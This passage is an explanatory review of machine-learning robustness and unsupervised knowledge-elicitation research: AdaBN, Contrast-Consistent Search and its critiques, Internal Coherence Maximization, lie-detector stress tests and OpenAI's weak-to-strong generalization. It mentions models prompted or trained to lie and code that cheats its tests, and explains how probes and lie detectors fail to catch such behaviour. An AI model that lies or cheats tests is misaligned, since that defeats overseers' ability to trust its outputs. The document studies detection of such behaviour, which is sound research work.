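Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method consistently improved robustness. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an improvement, because AugMix did better than the ordinary network in all four columns. However, its gain on French shopfronts was only 1.3 points, and its gain on shifted clothing was no larger than its gain on familiar clothing (from 77.6 to 80.4). The results support the slightly weaker conclusion that no method substantially improved robustness on every shift.

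Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and augmentation makes texture a less dependable cue, which may explain why it helps with paintings and blur. Distorting the texture of North American shopfronts does little to prepare a network for French ones, which differ in architecture and design.

The researchers presented some of these results as a rebuttal of Taori and colleagues, who had compared 204 models in 213 test conditions. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, so they defined a model's effective robustness as

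ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that they would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. By this measure, methods that protected models against synthetic corruptions often gave little or no protection against natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, and even that did not always work.

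Hendrycks and colleagues answered that synthetic augmentation had helped with real blur and real artworks. Taori and colleagues then applied their own analysis to the DeepAugment models. Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment gave 10 to 11 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. It gave none on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected much like ImageNet's test set, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. The two teams' measurements are compatible, because training on synthetic distortions can help with natural shifts, but mainly with those that change texture and fine detail.

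Whether augmentation or more data worked better also depended on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two versions of a large network, one pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures and the other trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Augmentation did better on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 44.5 against 51.7. The Instagram network did better on ImageNet-R, with an error rate of 24.2 percent against 47.9. The researchers warned that Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a real shift for that network.

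### Adjusting a trained network to new data

All these methods change how a network is built or trained. Burns and Steinhardt studied a way to adjust an already trained network to new images without labels, which takes fewer resources.

An image network contains many feature detectors, each of which responds to a pattern such as an edge or a patch of green. A common component called batch normalization keeps the output of each detector in a standard range, using a mean and a spread recorded during training. If the mushroom app from earlier meets pictures taken at dusk, its detectors may respond more weakly, and the recorded values no longer fit. Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN) measures the mean and spread again on the new pictures. If μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation from training and μ_t and σ_t are the new ones, AdaBN in effect changes a detector's output x to

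x̃ = (σ_s/σ_t)(x − μ_t) + μ_s.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) used this method to cut ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. It improved all 25 networks they took from a standard software library. They argued that a self-driving car in a sandstorm sees many pictures with the same corruption and could adapt to them. They recommended that researchers include adapted results whenever they report robustness scores.

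In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), Burns and Steinhardt tested the method on other kinds of distribution shift. The table shows accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are datasets of small images.

| Test set | What changed | Original network | With AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital corruption | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Texture and style | 7.1 | 10.2 |
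| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black border added | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Black border added | 22.6 | 11.8 |

AdaBN can exactly reverse a shift that turns every output x of a detector into ax + b, with the same a and b for every picture and every position in it. Dimming a picture evenly comes close to this kind of shift, but a black border changes only the edges. Because the border lowers the average brightness, AdaBN scales up the signals across the whole picture, which distorts the centre, where the object is.

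AdaBN can also fail when the pictures themselves have not changed but the mix of classes has. Burns and Steinhardt gave a numerical example that fits the mushroom app. Suppose an internal score averages −2 for poisonous mushrooms and +2 for edible ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the app calls anything below zero poisonous. In training, half the mushrooms are poisonous, so the mean score is 0. If seven in eight of a forager's mushrooms are poisonous, the mean becomes

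(7/8)(−2) + (1/8)(2) = −1.5.

AdaBN adds 1.5 to every score to bring the mean back to 0. The poisonous mushrooms now average −0.5, and the app labels about 31 percent of them edible, up from about 2 percent.

The researchers saw the same effect in a real network. When they adapted it to corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, its accuracy fell below 50 percent. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of its 37 normalization layers unadjusted. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which occur in every class, while later layers respond to features of particular classes.

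A third failure explains the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Developers usually crop or otherwise alter training pictures at random but leave test pictures alone, and AdaBN corrects for this harmless difference as if it were a distribution shift. When Burns and Steinhardt measured the new mean and spread on pictures altered in the same way as the training set, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose to 63.8 percent, slightly above the original network's, but accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 46.9 to 43.3 percent.

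Burns and Steinhardt's explanation for AdaBN's successes resembles the one in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. If every picture becomes greener, a little green is no longer evidence of a frog, and AdaBN accounts for this by resetting the average. It therefore works best on changes of style and texture. It cannot recover a feature that the network never learned to detect, so they suggested training networks to have more robust internal representations.

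Their case against relying on AdaBN is strong because they identified the assumption behind the method and showed what happens when it is false. They designed the black border to break that assumption, though, so it shows that AdaBN can fail badly but gives little evidence of how often it would. Their broader doubts about adapting networks to unlabelled data rest more on argument, since they tested only one method and a variant of it. Apart from its effect on accuracy, AdaBN had the benefit of bringing the network's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy on all five shifted datasets where they measured this, including ImageNetV2.

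Burns does not list this paper among the selected papers on his personal page, but it is the most direct baseline for judging his later work. In 2021 he was already working with a trained network's internal activations and with unlabelled data, and he distrusted a fix that had been shown to work mainly on one benchmark. Readers can check his later papers for the same caution, for tests on several distribution shifts, and for tests kept hidden from whoever designs the method.

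Finding these habits at a frontier lab would be weak evidence that they came from Steinhardt's group. Taori and colleagues tested on more kinds of shift than the group did. Schneider and colleagues, who worked in Germany, had said that adaptation would suit many applications but not all. The work on unforeseen attacks had an OpenAI co-author in 2019, four years before Burns's first large paper at OpenAI.

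## Finding what a model knows without labels

In 2022 Burns again worked with a trained network's activations and unlabelled data, this time to find a language model's *latent knowledge*. This is what the model represents internally as true, whether or not its output reflects it. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters cannot detect. In such cases the model's answers are unreliable, and people may be unable to supply correct labels for better training.

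In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues used experiments on existing models to study Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem posed by Christiano and colleagues. Steinhardt and Dan Klein, another Berkeley researcher, were co-authors. In the acknowledgements, Burns and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions and Jared Kaplan, who worked at Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early on. Anthropic therefore had a link to this research two years before it hired Burns.

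### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻, the question followed by "No".
2. Feed both texts to the language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each text. Call them φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
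3. Normalize the activations. The most obvious difference between the texts is the final word, so subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, and do the same for "No".
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations without changing the model. It computes p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b), where θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that x is true.

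Training adjusts θ and b to minimize a loss that contains no correct answers. With p⁺ for p(x⁺) and p⁻ for p(x⁻), the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The *consistency* term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The *confidence* term on the right is small only when at least one of them is close to 0. Here are four probes' outputs for the question about cats:

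| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The method needs both terms, because the undecided probe is perfectly consistent and the confidence term alone would favour the probe that rejects both answers. But a confidently wrong probe has the same loss as a confidently right one, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a score can't fall below 50 percent. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group that contains this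 claim is the false one.

### Accuracy and transfer

The researchers tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They used up to 1,000 examples from each, with equal numbers of each answer. For comparison, they used *zero-shot prompting* (asking the model directly without showing it examples) and adjusted its threshold so that half of the answers went each way. They also trained a probe on the correct labels to see how much they could learn from the activations. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

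| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS gained 4 points on average, but the gain would be just under 2 points without T5. The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much from one prompt wording to another.

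The researchers then tested whether CCS had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is good evidence of transfer, but the researchers normalized the activations separately for each dataset, so the probe needed a batch of unlabelled examples from the new task. AdaBN also needs such a batch, and it fails when the mix of classes changes. The datasets in this experiment were balanced, so they could not show whether CCS has the same weakness.

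In another test, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than the falsehoods. The result is better evidence that CCS is robust to strange input than that it can detect lies. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models that actively lie, and suggested lie detection as a future stress test.

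The researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the difference between the two activations in each pair varied most. This method does not check for consistency, but it reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. Most of the benefit therefore apparently came from constructing the contrast pairs, and little came from the loss.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

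Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in the required way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this reasoning fails. If a random half of the questions end with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every "Shed" question and the reverse for every "Banana" question. Each pair then has a loss of zero, whatever the right answers are. The same construction works for any division of the questions into two groups.

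The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. The researchers, who worked at Google, therefore tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews well. When they added the two random words, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA failed in the same way. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

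A second experiment replaced the word "banana" with a distraction that real datasets do contain, someone's opinion. The prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen view of each review. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her beliefs, because a probe could do equally well by checking whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice's dislike of capitalism led her to give wrong answers about companies, but she answered correctly on every other topic. Almost half of the CCS probes repeated her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly avoided this mistake.

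Even the choice between reasonable prompts affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Someone without labels would have no principled way to know which prompt was better.

Burns had anticipated part of this objection in a December 2022 essay, arguing that a model might have several truth-like features, but few enough that researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues, who received comments from Burns on a draft of their paper, replied that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Neither side had counted these features, so their number remained in dispute. The proof does show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found knowledge.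 CCS's results on ordinary datasets remain valid, but they depend on truth being the most prominent difference between the paired texts.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that changes the normalization. Normalizing removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which leaves CCS to find the next most prominent one. Cluster-norm sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" questions form separate clusters, this removes the difference between them. The method helps only if the clusters separate the activations by the distracting feature and not by truth.

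### Negated sentences

A probe may also fail on sentences with a different grammatical form. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects. On scientific facts, which were not in their training, the probes reached 81 to 83 percent accuracy. The researchers then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. This could happen if the probes responded to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together and not to the "doesn't". When the training included the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60 percent.

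CCS did no better on the same material, even though negation is central to the method. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation and trained probes on Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes had very low losses but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. One had a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. On average, it gave affirmative sentences a probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. It had learned to detect negation, which the normalization was supposed to remove.

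These pairs differ from those in the original paper, which mostly attached opposite answers to the same long text. The probe behind the published figures also had a hidden layer of 100 units, and could therefore use traces of negation that remain after the averages have gone. But the researchers tried several other versions with similar results. They agreed that a better normalization might fix this failure, and doubted that it would solve the general problem. If B means "people commonly believe x", then

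Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x or not B) = 1.

The property "true and commonly believed" is therefore just as consistent as "true", and a probe that finds it will look right until the model knows something most people don't.

Later work made progress on negation. *Truth is Universal*, which cites the earlier failure as its starting point, describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. So language models may have a representation of truth that covers negated sentences, despite the poor results of 2023.

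### Self-knowledge at Anthropic in 2022

Five months before the CCS paper appeared, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied the related problem of whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. The first author, Saurav Kadavath, had worked with Burns and Steinhardt on the MATH benchmark, and Kaplan was the last author.

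They defined P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. To train a model to estimate it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know" to the training set. Unlike CCS, this method requires questions whose correct answers are known.

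They then gave the trained model other kinds of task, which they called out-of-distribution. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could usually answer from those it could not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
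| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability carried over to every new task, but unevenly. The probabilities were often badly wrong, and mostly too low. On LAMBADA, the model was unsure of almost everything. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, but made the model overconfident instead of underconfident.

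The model had learned more than a fixed list of hard topics. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18 to 78 percent when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article. The researchers also compared two models of similar ability, and each gave scores about 6 percentage points higher to the questions that only it could answer. Because the difference was so small, much of P(IK) may measure how hard a question is.

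Kadavath and colleagues were testing models' self-knowledge under distribution shift at Anthropic well before Burns arrived. Berkeley's work may have influenced this research through Kadavath's earlier collaboration, but they also credit many previous studies of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Burns returned to unsupervised methods at Anthropic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) lists him as one of 15 authors, with Anthropic as his affiliation. Jiaxin Wen was the first author and Jan Leike the last. The team wanted to train a model on labels it had generated itself, without human labels, and called this a special case of weak-to-strong generalization.

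Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a labelled dataset D as

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how confidently the pretrained model can infer each label yᵢ for an input xᵢ from the other labelled examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to an arithmetic problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum of the natural logarithms is about −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, no better than chance, the sum is about −2.77. The contradiction penalty rules out giving every example the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict.

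Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and ask the model for the likeliest label given the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search continues.

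One of the paper's examples compares honesty with lying, and correct code with code that cheats its tests. Labels that rank honesty above lying but cheating above correct code are logically consistent, because each comparison has one winner. But a model that has learned what people mean by "harmless" can predict one comparison from the other, so it gives the mixed labels a lower score. ICM uses far more of the model's knowledge than CCS, which checks only whether two probabilities add up to one.

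The researchers compared the two methods using Llama models. The last column shows accuracy after training on correct labels or, for helpfulness, on labels from paid annotators.

| Task | CCS | ICM | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

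The comparison used CCS's best layer and best labelling. But it doesn't isolate the value of mutual predictability, because the ICM figures come from fine-tuning the language model, while CCS trains only a linear probe on fixed activations. Another check helps here, because labels with random errors at the same overall rate were much less useful than ICM's. This suggests that ICM's mistakes at least follow the model's own understanding of the task.

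ICM also did well on a task that people find hard, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. It reached about 80 percent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60 percent. The researchers then used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a *reward model* (a model that scores replies) on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so this result depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

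Wen and colleagues agreed with Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency, and wrote that mutual predictability addresses this criticism. Burns is a co-author, so this is also his most recent answer on record. Mutual predictability guards against random words and other arbitrary divisions, which a language model would struggle to predict from examples. It is less effective when every label matches Alice's stated opinion, because the model can then predict each label from the others very easily.

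The ICM paper itself reports a related limit, using an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM had to judge which poems were better without being told about this preference, and it did no better than chance. No unsupervised method could have succeeded, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors mentioning the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across many inputs. Choosing the most coherent set of answers then amounts to choosing the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned in pretraining. This explains how a model can improve without outside labels, but the answers with the shortest description need not be true, since "whatever Alice thinks" is also a very short description.

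### Three stress tests

Researchers connected to Anthropic later tested whether ordinary datasets had made these methods look better than they are. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) reported the results in full in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and Anthropic published their short account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, in March. The team included Fabien Roger, one of Wen's co-authors, but not Burns. The team tested CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting on Llama models, as well as *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labelled comparisons of numbers and then judge harder material.

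**Prominent features other than truth.** The researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random. When the mark was a character's agreement with the solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most, it fell by less than 5 points when the mark was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers also tested the methods on LIAR, a set of political claims labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning.

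**Unbalanced training sets.** Someone who wants to detect malicious code may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. This is a problem for CCS, which normalizes the activations of the "Yes" statements by subtracting their average. Suppose the activations contain a truth value of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In a balanced dataset, the "Yes" statements average 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If every claim in the dataset is correct, every "Yes" statement has the value +1 and so does the average. Subtracting it leaves 0 everywhere, so the probe has no differences in truth to learn from.

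CCS and PCA did get significantly worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. By the same arithmetic, they should also have failed when all the solutions were wrong, but they did as well as before or better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. On Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer commands, the task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use them, scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

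The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which have no definite answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. They measured what share of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. A share of about half means the method was similarly confident in both. Every method without full labels scored below 60 percent. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal statements as correct.

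The two "hopes" were to combine many unsupervised probes, and to train a single probe on both CCS's loss and easy labelled examples. Both helped in some cases. For example, a combination of PCA probes avoided the political trap in LIAR, but not a similar one in a dataset of online comments. No technique was reliable across the three challenges. Applying the cluster-based normalization to some of the data did not change the researchers' conclusions.

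These results are only indirect evidence against ICM. Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used a prompting method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, and they tested no method that fine-tunes the model. They also acknowledged that some of their datasets were artificial. Their main warning still applies to ICM: people want to use these methods on tasks where they don't have the correct answers, so a failure may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

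### Distribution shift or ambiguity?

Distribution shift explains some of these failures well. Kadavath and colleagues trained their model on trivia and tested it on code, and Levinstein and Herrmann trained their probes on labelled affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones. In Ctrl-Z, the mix of safe and malicious commands differed between training and testing, which is the same kind of change that made AdaBN fail in the mushroom example.

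Recent work on lie detection has found similar results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models whose prompts gave them instructions or incentives to lie, and found that detection improved as models became more capable. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models *trained* to lie. Only a method that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

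But several of the most damaging failures involve no shift between training and test data. Farquhar and colleagues trained and tested their probes on reviews with the same random words. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes failed on the kind of sentence pairs they had trained on, and the LIAR test used the same type of political claim throughout. In these cases the training signal is ambiguous because it fits truth and some other feature equally well. Since this problem arises without a shift, this part of the evidence favours a separate origin over continuity.

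Ambiguity also causes many failures under distribution shift, so the two are easy to confuse. If the mushroom app relies on mown lawns, the fault is there from the start, and a mushroom in the woods only exposes it. A developer can often remove this kind of ambiguity by photographing mushrooms elsewhere and labelling them. Doing the same for latent knowledge would require labelled cases where the truth differs from what people believe, and people lack those labels.

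Researchers can still build partial substitutes. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and checked them by hand. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when true and false answers came from the same character. The researchers called for training data that separates truth from the features that usually accompany it. Their reasoning is similar to that behind ImageNet-A, but the approach works only where people can still tell which answers are true.

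## Weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses no labels. At OpenAI, Burns studied what a model learns from partly wrong labels, since people will probably be able to give advanced models some guidance even when they can't judge every answer. This work became the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its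 work. Anthropic tested a version of this idea in 2026.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised share. One of them said this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

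At least six of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by August 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who left after Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner earlier (Fortune, 2024). Leike and Burns both went to Anthropic. Pavel Izmailov, the second author, had moved to OpenAI's reasoning research by February 2024. He later contributed to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and was due to become an assistant professor at New York University in autumn 2025, according to a notice for one of his talks.

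### The experiment

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model on which to test human supervision. Burns and colleagues therefore used an analogy, in which a small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large model plays the part of the superhuman system. The experiment has four steps:

1. Split a dataset in two, and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half with correct labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
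2. Have the weak supervisor label the second half. Some of its labels are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the *strong student*, on those labels. Then test it on new questions whose correct answers the researchers know.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, a rough measure of what the large model can do when it tries its best.

The student might simply copy the supervisor, mistakes included, or it might do better. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much better:

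PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In a February 2024 talk, Burns and Izmailov gave typical scores for the language tasks. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, got about 62 percent right, and GPT-4 got about 90 percent right after training on correct labels. If GPT-4 reached 76 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, the PGR would be (76 − 62)/(90 − 62) = 14/28, or 50 percent.

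PGR and accuracy can rank students differently. In a smaller experiment with images, the researchers used AlexNet, which was 56.6 percent accurate, to supervise two newer networks. One reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of 58 percent. The other reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 42 percent. The second network was more accurate but fell further short of its ceiling.

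The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. For the language tasks, the researchers tuned their methods using only the smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. The Berkeley group took the same precaution in 2019, when it reserved six attacks for testing only.

### Results in three settings

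| Setting | Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess | Finding the best first move in a puzzle | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
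| Reward modelling | Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Student models did better than the weaker models that supervised them in almost every pairing the researchers tried. As the student got larger, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose on the language tasks but fell in chess. The language result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise much stronger models.

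A student model can have a positive PGR even if the weak labels didn't help it. The pretraining data included chess games, so the models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse after training on the supervisor's labels than before.

A listener raised a similar doubt at a talk in December 2023, asking whether GPT-4 would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting without fine-tuning was competitive for the largest models but much worse for smaller ones. The paper's experiments support this, although fine-tuning with the confidence term generally did better than prompting with weakly labelled examples. Some of GPT-4's knowledge was therefore easy to bring out by prompting alone.

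The poor results on reward modelling matter most for alignment. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model inherits most of its supervisors' limits, the assistant may inherit them too. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

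### Letting the student disagree

With unlimited data and perfect training, a student would reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, and the PGR would be zero. In practice, students often improve at first and then begin to copy their supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, the PGR on the language tasks rose by 15 percentage points. They called this cheating, because finding the best moment requires correct labels.

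The *auxiliary confidence loss* is a legitimate way to get part of the same benefit. Let s be the student's probability that the answer is yes, w the supervisor's probability, and ŝ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Training then minimizes

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ),

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly a prediction fits a target. This is the same as training the student towards the single target (1 − α)w + αŝ. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

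Suppose a weak supervisor gives a mushroom a 0.3 probability of being edible, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's prediction barely changes. The term would also reinforce a student's confident mistake. It therefore works best when the student is more accurate than the supervisor, and it slightly hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

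The researchers chose the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as yes, which assumes that the dataset has equal numbers of each answer. Burns and Steinhardt had shown in 2021 how badly Adaptive Batch Normalization can fail when the mix of classes changes. In the OpenAI paper, the researchers acknowledge a similar dependence. They recommend estimating the proportion of yes answers from the supervisor's predictions when classes are unbalanced, and report that confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced training data.

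In *bootstrapping*, another approach to wide gaps, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on. With two models in between, accuracy on chess puzzles kept rising as the final student grew, instead of levelling off as it had before. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, as one would expect, since chess was the only setting in which wider gaps had clearly lowered the PGR.

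### Two weaknesses in the analogy

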